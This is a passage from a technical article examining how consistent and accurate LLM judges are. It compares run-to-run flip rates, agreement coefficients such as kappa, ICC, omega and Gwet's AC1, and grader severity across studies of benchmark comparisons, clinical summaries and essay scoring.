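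Over 500 prompts, this noise alone gives the candidate's win rate a standard deviation of √(0.025/500), or 0.7 percentage points. The choice of prompts matters much more. The win rate's total standard error is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points, and a noiseless judge would lower it only to 2.1. Ayyagari reached a similar conclusion by resampling prompts and runs. On Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate with confidence, and removing the run-to-run noise did not change that count.

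With other judges the top places did change. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in 51% to 62% of the pairs of runs, depending on the tie-breaking rule. Haiku 4.5 changed almost no verdicts, but its top five still differed in 36% to 56% of the pairs because two candidates were nearly tied for fifth place. The stability of a ranking therefore depends on how close the candidates are as well as on the judge, and a researcher cannot infer it from the flip rate.

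### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and at temperature zero it always takes the token with the highest number. This rule involves no randomness, but the numbers can vary slightly. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

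Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced the problem to batching in a 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A provider's server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware groups the additions. That size depends on how busy the server is, so users cannot control it. The company sent the same prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical.

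A tiny numerical difference has no effect unless two tokens are nearly tied for the highest probability. But once one token changes, everything after it can change too. Ayyagari's judges wrote an explanation before each verdict, so repeated runs could diverge at many points. Flips cluster on a minority of comparisons, perhaps because a slightly different explanation is unlikely to reverse the verdict when one answer is clearly better.

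Ayyagari could not inspect the provider's servers and treats batching only as a likely cause. Other possible causes are differences between hardware generations and, in models that send each token through only some of their parts, routing that depends on other users' requests.

### Three other studies, and why their results differ

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found more instability. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs on a question differed from the judge's most common verdict. A few questions accounted for most of this. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight questions per judge were above 20%. On the least consistent question, the most common verdict was a tie, which appeared in only 44% of the runs.

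*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports even lower self-agreement for three open-weight models, each run three times with random sampling. When the models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench the values were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56.

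By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found high consistency at temperature zero. They ran 17 of their 21 judges three to five times on the same items. Krippendorff's alpha between runs averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench, and eight judges exceeded 0.95. On JudgeBench, a set of harder items with objectively correct answers, the average was 0.91.

These figures are in different units, so part of the disagreement is only apparent. Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of runs outside the majority, while Ayyagari counts pairs of runs that disagree. If a judge prefers answer A in 80% of its runs, the minority share is 20%, but two random runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. The results can be converted approximately into shares of disagreeing pairs:

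| Study | Judges and setting | Published result | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | 17 judges, temperature 0, MT-Bench | Krippendorff's alpha 0.94 | about 3% to 4% |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro, temperature 0, Arena-Hard | 4.9% flips | 4.9% |
| Yagubyan | Two small OpenAI models, temperature 1 | 13.6% of runs off the majority | about 18% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen 3, sampling on, MT-Bench | Same verdict in all three runs on 61% of items | at least 26% |

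The conversion for Norman and colleagues assumes that a judge's verdicts divide evenly among two or three categories. The figure for Yagubyan comes from the published results for each question and assumes two-way splits. The figure for Haldar and Hockenmaier follows because at least two of the three pairs disagree whenever three verdicts are not all the same.

Temperature explains much of the remaining gap. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons at temperature zero, the share of runs that disagreed with the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari's 4.9% would be roughly 3.4% by the same measure.

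The difficulty of the comparisons also matters. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which the judges scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average when rating them separately. Ayyagari's candidates ranged from strong models to weak ones, and all faced the same older model, so many comparisons were probably one-sided. A high flip rate between two nearly equal answers is not a serious fault in a judge, since either verdict is defensible. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers from run to run, so some of the flips may be due to order rather than random sampling.

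The choice of coefficient can raise or lower the result. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, so it depends on how evenly the verdicts are divided. A flip rate of 4.9% gives an alpha of about 0.90 for a candidate that wins half of its comparisons, but only 0.48 for one that wins 95% of them. The intraclass correlation also depends on the spread of the data. Yagubyan also had the judges score single answers 50 times on a ten-point scale and reports an ICC(2,1) of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Nearly all of the answers were good, so the true scores varied little. The same judges would probably have higher coefficients on answers of more varied quality.

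### McDonald's omega over repeated runs

In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) measured the consistency of repeated judgments with McDonald's omega, a coefficient usually used for questionnaires. Three small open-weight models picked the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, and repeated every choice 100 times. The researchers treated the 100 runs as the items of a test and called the resulting omega internal consistency. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, depending on the judge, benchmark and temperature. At temperature zero it was exactly 1. They ran the models on their own two graphics cards, where no other users' requests could change the batch.

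The label is misleading because every column of the table holds the same question, with the same five answers in the same order, rather than a different part of a test. Only the random draw changes across the 100 runs. Milano and Marocco also repeated only the random draw, using simulated questionnaire respondents, and called their version generative stability, which is a better name for this quantity too.

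Omega also has no advantage over simpler coefficients here, because repeated runs of one judge differ in quality only by chance. Their true loadings are equal, so omega and Cronbach's alpha both estimate the intraclass correlation for an average of 100 runs. The runs also have the same true severity, so the consistency and agreement versions of that correlation are equal.

A coefficient for an average of 100 runs is a poor guide to the reliability of a single run. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an omega of 0.99 over 100 parallel runs corresponds to a single-run reliability of only 0.50, and an omega of 0.70 to about 0.02. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty apply the usual labels, which put 0.70 at the boundary between "questionable" and "acceptable", but if that coefficient were accurate, the judge's individual choices would be almost pure noise.

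That is hard to believe, and the estimates themselves are probably unstable. MT-Bench has eight question categories, and the researchers drew one question from each, so they estimated the 100 loadings behind that benchmark's omega from only eight questions. Omega is also meant for numerical scores, whereas the data are letters from A to E that refer to answers in an arbitrary order. Some results look odd, for this reason or another. For the Llama judge on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, omega was 0.63 at temperature 1 and only 0.53 at temperature 0.25, although the lower temperature makes the model's choices less random. A flip rate or Krippendorff's alpha for categories would have been easier to interpret.

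Schroeder and Wood-Doughty are right to warn against "fixed randomness". A judge run at temperature zero gives only one of the verdicts it might have given, and the perfect omega shows only that it repeats that verdict.

### What averaging removes

Averaging several runs, or taking a majority vote, reduces the noise from the random draw. Yagubyan estimated how quickly the noise falls by comparing the majority vote of a few runs with that of all 50. A single run matched the final verdict 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took three runs, and reaching 95% took eleven. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 were not enough for 95%.

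Close questions need so many runs because the majority is narrow. If a judge chooses answer A with probability 0.6, A wins a majority vote of eleven runs about 75% of the time, and it takes more than 60 runs for A to win 95% of the time. In such a case the split is more informative than the winner, so a researcher could report that the judge chooses A in 60% of its runs.

A vote can also bring a judge closer to human raters. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries:

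| Judge | One run | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 model | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling makes a judge more consistent but less accurate. The evidence for lower accuracy is weak, because the differences from a single run are 0.2 to 0.7 points, and ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 2.1 points. The table fits a simpler explanation, that one run without sampling is about as good as any other single run and the gain comes from voting.

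Spearman's correction gives the upper limit on that gain. GPT-4o-mini had a rescoring reliability of 0.58 in Yagubyan, so averaging an unlimited number of its repeat scores could raise its correlation with any outside measure by about a third. Averaging could add almost nothing for a judge whose reliability is already near 1.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compares scores from Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with scores from nine people on 300 short answers, each scored from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times. Llama gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Their average scores correlated with the human averages at only 0.28 and 0.34, and were 23 and 10 points above them. More runs would have repeated the same errors. Noise in the human scores cannot explain the weak correlations, because the average correlation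 between two raters was 0.97. Agreement this close is rare for ratings of quality, however, which is a reason for some caution about the human scores.

### What stays the same in every run

Norman and colleagues found that two of the eight judges with a test-retest alpha above 0.95 on MT-Bench had a strong position bias, a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha, 0.992, which means that fewer than 1% of its repeated verdicts differed, but swapping the two answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 on MT-Bench, and swapping the answers changed 12% of its verdicts.

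Norman and colleagues measure the bias itself as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favour the first answer, and report 0.19 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These values are hard to reconcile with the other figures. Without ties, a bias of 0.19 requires at least 38% of the verdicts to change after a swap, twice as many as they observed. The treatment of ties may explain the gap. Either way, swapping the answers changed far more verdicts than a new run did, and repeated runs with the answers in a fixed order could not have revealed this.

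A researcher can cancel out a judge's constant preference for the first position by having it evaluate every pair in both orders and averaging the results. The same method works for other influences, but only if the researcher knows to vary them. When Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

Repeating or rearranging the prompt doesn't change a judge's own preferences. In Ayyagari's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard in all ten runs, while the three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B higher in all ten. Each judge was consistent, but they disagreed, so at least one was wrong. Gemini may have favored its own answers, or the judges may have treated incomplete answers differently, since about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers were cut off at a length limit. Preferences can also differ between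 versions of a judge. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of candidates.

Agreement with human labels is separate evidence, and its size depends on the statistic. Norman and colleagues found that on MT-Bench the exact-match rate, the share of verdicts identical to the human ones, was 34 to 41 percentage points above Cohen's kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a match rate of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51. The correction for chance, to which they attribute the gap, explains only about 8 of those 34 points. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, and a match rate of 0.85 would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67, or about 0.77. Most of the rest probably arises because the match rate leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was only 10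 points.

### Human raters' agreement with themselves

It would help to know how often people change their own verdicts, but the usual benchmarks for generated text don't include this data because nobody asked the annotators to label the same item twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that intra-rater reliability, a rater's agreement with their own earlier ratings, is a standard statistic in essay grading, physical therapy and clinical diagnosis.

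Researchers often fill the gap with agreement between different people. Yagubyan compares the 86% consistency of the OpenAI judges with the 81% agreement between human raters on MT-Bench, and Haldar and Hockenmaier observe that the judges agree with themselves more than people agree with each other on a benchmark of summaries. Neither comparison shows that the judges are more consistent than people, because two people disagree partly over taste, and differences in taste between people don't add error when one person rates the same answer twice.

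The comparison does provide a lower limit. Let V be the variance from differences between answers that all raters perceive alike, W the variance from each rater's lasting personal tastes, and N the variance from momentary noise. Then

agreement between two raters = V / (V + W + N)

agreement of one rater with themselves = (V + W) / (V + W + N)

Unless raters change their standards between sessions, their agreement with themselves cannot be lower than their agreement with each other. Haldar and Hockenmaier found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 between people on MT-Bench, so people's self-agreement should be at least about that high. Llama 3.1, with a self-agreement of 0.27, is therefore probably less consistent than a human rater. The DeepSeek model (0.51) and Qwen 3 (0.56) are above this minimum, so they could be more or less consistent than a person.

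Answering this directly would require the same annotators to judge the same answers again some weeks later. Even then, their memory of their first verdicts could inflate the result, as Kuder and Richardson warned about repeated tests.

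## Clinical summaries scored five times: a high ICC with a low kappa

A rubric is a list of criteria with a short scale for each, so a judge that follows one gives each response several small scores. The judge can look much more or less stable depending on whether a researcher adds these scores up, averages them over runs, or reads them one at a time. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) report an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.88 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 for the same judge, prompt and runs.

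The responses were 122 summary statements by medical students who had practised on virtual patients, which are simulated cases on a computer. A weak statement reports that a man came in with chest pain. A better one gives his age and risk factors and describes the pain as acute, substernal and radiating to the left arm, which already points toward a diagnosis. The statements came from Hege, Kiesewetter and Adler (2020), in *Automatic analysis of summary statements in virtual patients*, where two experts had scored them on six components:

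- semantic qualifiers, such as "acute" or "unilateral" (0 to 2)
- transformation of raw findings into medical terms, such as "fever" for a temperature of 39.4 °C (0 to 2)
- narrowing, the use of key features that reduce the number of possible diagnoses (0 to 2)
- a global rating (0 to 2)
- factual accuracy (0 or 1)
- use of the patient's name (0 or 1)

Stadler and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, and a compressed version of the small open-weight model Mistral 7B. They used four prompts, all of which contained the rubric and the case. The first had nothing else, and the second added "Let's think step by step". The third added three scored examples, and the fourth added the examples, the reasons for their scores, and the step-by-step phrase. Five runs of every combination produced 58,560 scores. Each cell below gives the ICC first and Fleiss'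 kappa second:

| Model | Rubric only | Step by step | Examples | Examples with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 / 0.59 | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.92 |
| Mistral Large | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 / 0.32 | 0.89 / 0.39 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.52 |

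Claude repeated itself almost perfectly. Three other combinations share an ICC of 0.92, but their kappas are 0.52, 0.59 and 0.66.

### How both figures can be right

Stadler and colleagues used a one-way random-effects ICC for the average of five runs, which is ICC(1,5) in Shrout and Fleiss's notation. They do not say whether they computed it from individual component scores or from each statement's total.

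Averaging alone explains much of the gap between the ICC and kappa. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an ICC of 0.88 for the average of five runs corresponds to 0.59 for one run, and 0.92 corresponds to 0.70. Mistral Large with the step-by-step prompt had an ICC of 0.98, which corresponds to 0.91 for one run, the same as its kappa. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016), which Stadler and colleagues followed, recommends the single-measurement form if the application will rest on one measurement. Teaching software would probably score each statement once, and Stadler and colleagues compared each run with the experts separately. On Koo and Li's scale, Mistral 7B's best result drops from "excellent" at 0.92 to "moderate" at 0.70. The guide also recommends a two-way model for retests, but that matters little here because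 no run should be systematically stricter than another.

The rest of the gap comes from how the coefficients treat small changes. Suppose a judge scores four statements twice on qualifiers, transformation and narrowing, in that order:

| Statement | Run 1 | Total | Run 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| C | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 |
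| D | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 |

The totals ranked the statements in the same order both times, but 5 of the 12 component scores changed. Observed agreement is 7/12 = 0.58 and chance agreement is 0.40, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.18/0.60 = 0.31. For the same 12 scores, the mean squares are 0.77 between scores and 0.21 within them, so the one-way ICC for one run is 0.56/0.98 = 0.57. The ICC is higher because every change was by a single point, which it treats as a small error and plain kappa treats as complete disagreement. The totals agree even more closely because a point gained on one component can cancel a point lost on another, as happened with statements A and C.

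| What the coefficient covers | One run | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa, 12 component scores | 0.31 | – |
| One-way ICC, 12 component scores | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| One-way ICC, four totals | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The first two rows nearly match Mistral 7B's 0.32 and 0.88, so averaging and partial credit are enough to produce the published gap, even if Stadler and colleagues never summed the components.

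They offer a different explanation, that a model may be systematically biased because it anchors its scale differently from the experts. This cannot be right, since neither coefficient uses the experts' scores, and a constant offset from those scores would not change either coefficient. If instead some runs were stricter than others, the one-way ICC would fall too.

The choice of coefficient depends on how the scores are used. A school that ranks students by their totals needs an ICC for totals and, as with essays, a second piece of writing from each student. A student who reads "transformation: 0" needs to know whether the software would return the same category tomorrow. The right measure is a kappa for that component, or the share of its scores that change between runs. In the small example, a new run would preserve the ranking but change five of the twelve pieces of feedback. Stadler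 and colleagues want the scores for feedback and treat Fleiss' kappa as their main benchmark. But they publish only one kappa for each model and prompt, so a teacher cannot tell which components are unstable.

The five runs of each combination also followed one another within one or two hours, so they miss any changes a provider makes over weeks. This timing makes it hard to explain why adding "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4o's kappa between runs from 0.59 to 0.94 while its average agreement with the experts stayed at 0.58. The models had instructions to return only scores, so they had no room to write out any steps. The phrase may have had some other effect, or the provider's servers may have been in a different state during those hours.

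### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

Stadler and colleagues chose two other coefficients to measure agreement with the experts because kappa can be low when most items fall into one category. Gwet's *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) introduced AC1 to avoid this problem. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term.

The reasoning, set out in Gwet's handbook chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, is that raters classify easy cases without guessing, so they can agree by luck only on hard ones. Two categories guessed at random match half the time, which makes chance agreement half the probability that at least one rater guesses. Nobody can observe that probability. Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of ratings in one of two categories. The approximation is 1 when the raters use both categories equally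 and close to 0 when they put nearly everything into one. Chance agreement is then

chance = 2π(1 − π)

For the two raters who agreed on 90 of 100 items and each accepted 93, the chance agreement used in AC1 is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13. AC1 is therefore (0.90 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13) = 0.77/0.87 = 0.89, whereas kappa was 0.23.

AC2 extends AC1 to ordered categories by giving partial credit for near misses. In one of the chapter's examples, this weighting raises Gwet's coefficient from 0.50 to 0.82 and a version of kappa from 0.48 to 0.74. The AC2 values for Stadler's three-level components are therefore not directly comparable with the AC1 values for the two-level ones.

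Silveira and Siqueira (2022) defend AC1 in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*. They computed eleven coefficients for all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with up to 68 observations, and judged AC1 and an older coefficient, G, the best. G is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. But they used G as their benchmark, and it ignores how the ratings divide between the categories, so the comparison favors coefficients that do not penalize lopsided ratings.

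*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) makes the opposing case. It points out that AC1's correction for chance, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two independent raters *disagree*. As the categories become more lopsided, chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1 subtracts less for it. In the paper's example, two raters each accept 90% of the items and never reject the same one, which is the worst agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

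Vach and Gerke conclude that the Landis and Koch labels for kappa should not be applied to AC1. Stadler and colleagues apply them but warn that AC1 and AC2 tend to be higher than kappa. The choice of coefficient can change the label. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.63 ("substantial") and an AC1 of 0.885 ("almost perfect") for the same 1,170 decisions by two hospital raters.

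Whether Gwet's small chance term is reasonable depends on why the ratings are lopsided. It is reasonable if nearly all the cases are easy. But a scorer that gives everything the same rating without reading it also produces lopsided ratings, and AC1 does not distinguish between the two situations.

### Agreement with the experts

Examples with reasons gave the best agreement for every model. These are the averages of AC1 and AC2 over the six components and five runs, with the share of exact matches for the last prompt:

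| Model | Rubric only | Step by step | Examples | Examples with reasons | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 60% |

Claude was the most stable judge but the second most accurate. Examples without reasons made Mistral Large worse, partly because its AC1 for factual accuracy fell to 0.53. Most of the gains were in components that require interpretation. With examples and reasons, AC2 rose from 0.33 to 0.71 for Claude on semantic qualifiers and from 0.24 to 0.65 for GPT-4o on transformation.

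Stadler and colleagues conclude that agreement is usually higher on the two-level components than on the three-level ones, and add that the distribution of the experts' scores may be part of the reason. A simple check is to compute the coefficient for a scorer that always gives the experts' most common score. Hege and colleagues published the distribution for all 125 original statements, three of which Stadler and colleagues used as examples and left out of the test. Since Stadler and colleagues do not name their AC2 weights, the ranges below run from linear to quadratic weights:

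| Component | Experts' scores | Always the most common score | Best model and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's name | 80 no, 45 yes | 0.49 | 0.985 (Claude) |
| Factual accuracy | 17 inaccurate, 108 accurate | 0.84 | 0.880 (GPT-4o) |
| Semantic qualifiers | 44 zeros, 68 ones, 13 twos | 0.67–0.82 | 0.876 (Mistral 7B) |
| Narrowing | 29 zeros, 79 ones, 17 twos | 0.75–0.87 | 0.842 (Mistral Large) |
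| Global rating | 32 zeros, 84 ones, 9 twos | 0.79–0.89 | 0.921 (Mistral Large) |

The published counts for transformation add up to only 124. Only the result for the patient's name is far above what a scorer could get without reading the statements. Mistral 7B, which was best on qualifiers, did very badly on the name, with an AC1 of at most 0.29. Claude's values for the global rating, 0.80 to 0.82, count as "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, but a constant score of 1 would do about as well.

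Factual accuracy is the clearest case. Without examples, Mistral 7B had an AC1 of 0.840 in every run, almost exactly what it would get by calling every statement accurate, so it probably called nearly all of them accurate. The rule-based program that Hege and colleagues had built for the same task found only 5 of the 17 inaccurate statements. Its kappa was 0.37, and they concluded that the category needed more work. AC1 for the same counts is 0.86, higher than Mistral Large's best result. Feedback on accuracy matters most to the few students who got a fact wrong, and the share of errors that the judge finds is the useful figure for them.

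The confidence intervals can also be too narrow. Stadler and colleagues computed the 95% interval for Claude's AC1 on the patient's name from the differences between five runs. The runs gave identical results, so the published interval is 0.985 to 0.985. It doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 122 statements, which alone gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points for a judge that matches the experts on 80% of them.

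The reference scores came from two experts, who scored 25 statements, discussed their differences, scored the other 100, and settled every remaining disagreement by discussion. Neither article reports how closely they agreed before discussion, so readers can't correct the results for noise in the experts' scores or work out how closely a third expert would have matched them. One of the experts, Hege, also helped review the prompts, which may have brought the models closer to these two experts' reading of the rubric than to other people's.

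Stadler and colleagues collected the scores between July and September 2025, using versions of GPT-4o from May 2024, Mistral Large from November 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025. They excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They argue that careful prompts and evaluation matter more than the choice of model. Their averages are evidence against this, since Mistral Large with its worst prompt (0.73) agreed with the experts slightly better than GPT-4o with its best (0.72).

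## Twelve language models grading the same essays

A judge can repeat its own scores almost perfectly and still mark much harder than another judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured such differences by having twelve language models grade the same essays.

The study used 977 practice essays in Portuguese for the Enem, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from the ASAP collection, which have scores from two trained raters. Graders give an Enem essay up to 200 points, in steps of 40, on each of five competencies, so the total runs from 0 to 1,000. The judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta, and Qwen 3 32B. Each judge graded every Brazilian essay at least three times at temperature 0.7. All except Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable partway through, did the same with the English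 essays. The study took about 110,000 calls and cost about $460. Sunkavalli pre-registered it, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting data.

### Separating a severe grader from a weak essay

A low mark can come from a weak essay or a severe grader. When graders mark different essays, their averages mix the two. Many-facet Rasch measurement, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates them separately. For any two neighbouring marks, such as 120 and 160 points, the model predicts the odds that a grader gives the higher one:

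log(odds of the higher mark) = quality of the essay − severity of the grader − difficulty of the competency − threshold for that step

All four terms share one scale, measured in logits. With the human scores at zero, Llama 3.3 was the most lenient judge, with a severity of −0.38, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe, at 2.34. If an essay has a quality of 1 and the other two terms are zero, the odds of the higher mark are e^1.38, or about 4 to 1, with Llama 3.3 and e^−1.34, or about 1 to 4, with Sonnet 4.6.

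Graders do not all need to mark the same essays, as long as shared essays link them. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) fitted rater models to a German language exam in which 18 raters marked 307 writers and 88% of the possible ratings were missing. Two raters marked each essay, and one rater also marked two essays from each colleague's pile. If one rater is half a point stricter than a second on their shared essays, and the second is half a point stricter than a third, the model can compare the first with the third even if those two share no essays.

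Sunkavalli's judges all marked the same essays, so ranking the judges by their average scores gave the same order as the statistical model. The averages are also safer to use because the model fitted the data poorly. It assumes that the five competency scores are independent after accounting for essay quality and judge severity, but the scores were still correlated.

The model can also reveal faults in the answer scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech on a questionnaire that people had already used. On the items about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds between answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably require a more hateful comment. The models still agreed closely on the violence item, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76.

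### Similar correlations, 219 points apart

These are the results on the Brazilian essays, with scores averaged over three runs:

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
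| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The correlations all lie between 0.47 and 0.56, but the severities span 219 points, more than twice the difference allowed between the two people who grade each Enem essay. Under the 2026 rules of Inep (2026), the government institute that runs the exam, a third person grades the essay if the first two totals differ by more than 100 points.

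A made-up example with two graders shows why the correlation misses this. Grader B gives every essay exactly 200 points less than Grader A:

| Essay | Human score | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 500 | 300 |
| 2 | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | 600 | 700 | 500 |
| 4 | 700 | 600 | 400 |
| 5 | 800 | 800 | 600 |

Both graders correlate with the human scores at 0.80, because subtracting a constant does not change a correlation. Quadratic weighted kappa falls, because its denominator includes the squared difference between the averages. Each column has a variance of 20,000, and each grader's covariance with the human scores is 16,000. Kappa is therefore 32,000/40,000 = 0.80 for Grader A and 32,000/(40,000 + 200²) = 0.40 for Grader B. The agreement version of the intraclass correlation would fall in the same way. People who use the Enem to get a secondary-school certificate need at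 least 500 points on the essay. The human and Grader A would each pass four of these five writers, and Grader B would pass only two.

Differences in severity lower kappa, but kappa cannot measure them because other disagreements lower it too. Llama 3.3 and Opus 4.5 have nearly the same kappa, 0.38 and 0.36, although their average scores are 157 points apart.

The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites that correct students' practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual raters. If those websites mark generously, a judge that looks severe may be close to the official standard. The 219-point difference between two judges does not depend on how the websites mark. The unknown raters probably also lower the correlations. On the English essays, the correlation with one trained rater was 0.51 to 0.69 for the best judge in each set and 0.62 to 0.77 for the other trained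 rater.

Trained human raters differed much less in severity. The two raters of the English essays were about 1% of the score range apart on average, whereas the judges spanned 15% to 33% of it. A range over eleven judges would normally be wider than a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was 8 to 15 times as large as the human raters'.

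Human raters are not always so close. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) compared ten models with two certified raters on 120 Chinese essays by 30 American college students. The two raters were 0.6 logits apart on overall scores, more than a third of the distance between the most lenient and the most severe model. In the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, Jiao and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models because the study included so few students.

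Sunkavalli also expected severity to distort comparisons between judges, since a severe judge gets a lower kappa even if it orders the essays well. To test this, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by kappa with and without the correction. Sixteen pairs swapped ranks, but the largest change was 0.029, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. With a threshold that high, the test could have detected only large effects.

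### Severity does not carry over to another task

Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe judge on the Brazilian essays but only the sixth most severe of eleven on the English ones. Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge in Portuguese, scored the English essays lower than the human raters did, by 19% of the score range. Sunkavalli's paraphrase of the Portuguese grading guide changed the order of 3 of the 55 pairs of judges, while a paraphrase of the English guide changed the order of 12.

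Severity also varied with the quality of the essay. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Chance exaggerates this pattern. An essay with a very low human score was probably scored somewhat too low by chance, so any other scorer will tend to rate it higher. For the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by grouping essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. The judges were still more severe on the stronger essays in two of the four essay sets, but not in a third, and in the set of long narratives they were more severe on the weaker essays.

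In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) found on three essay collections that models often scored grammar and conventions more harshly than people did.

### A new model version as a retest

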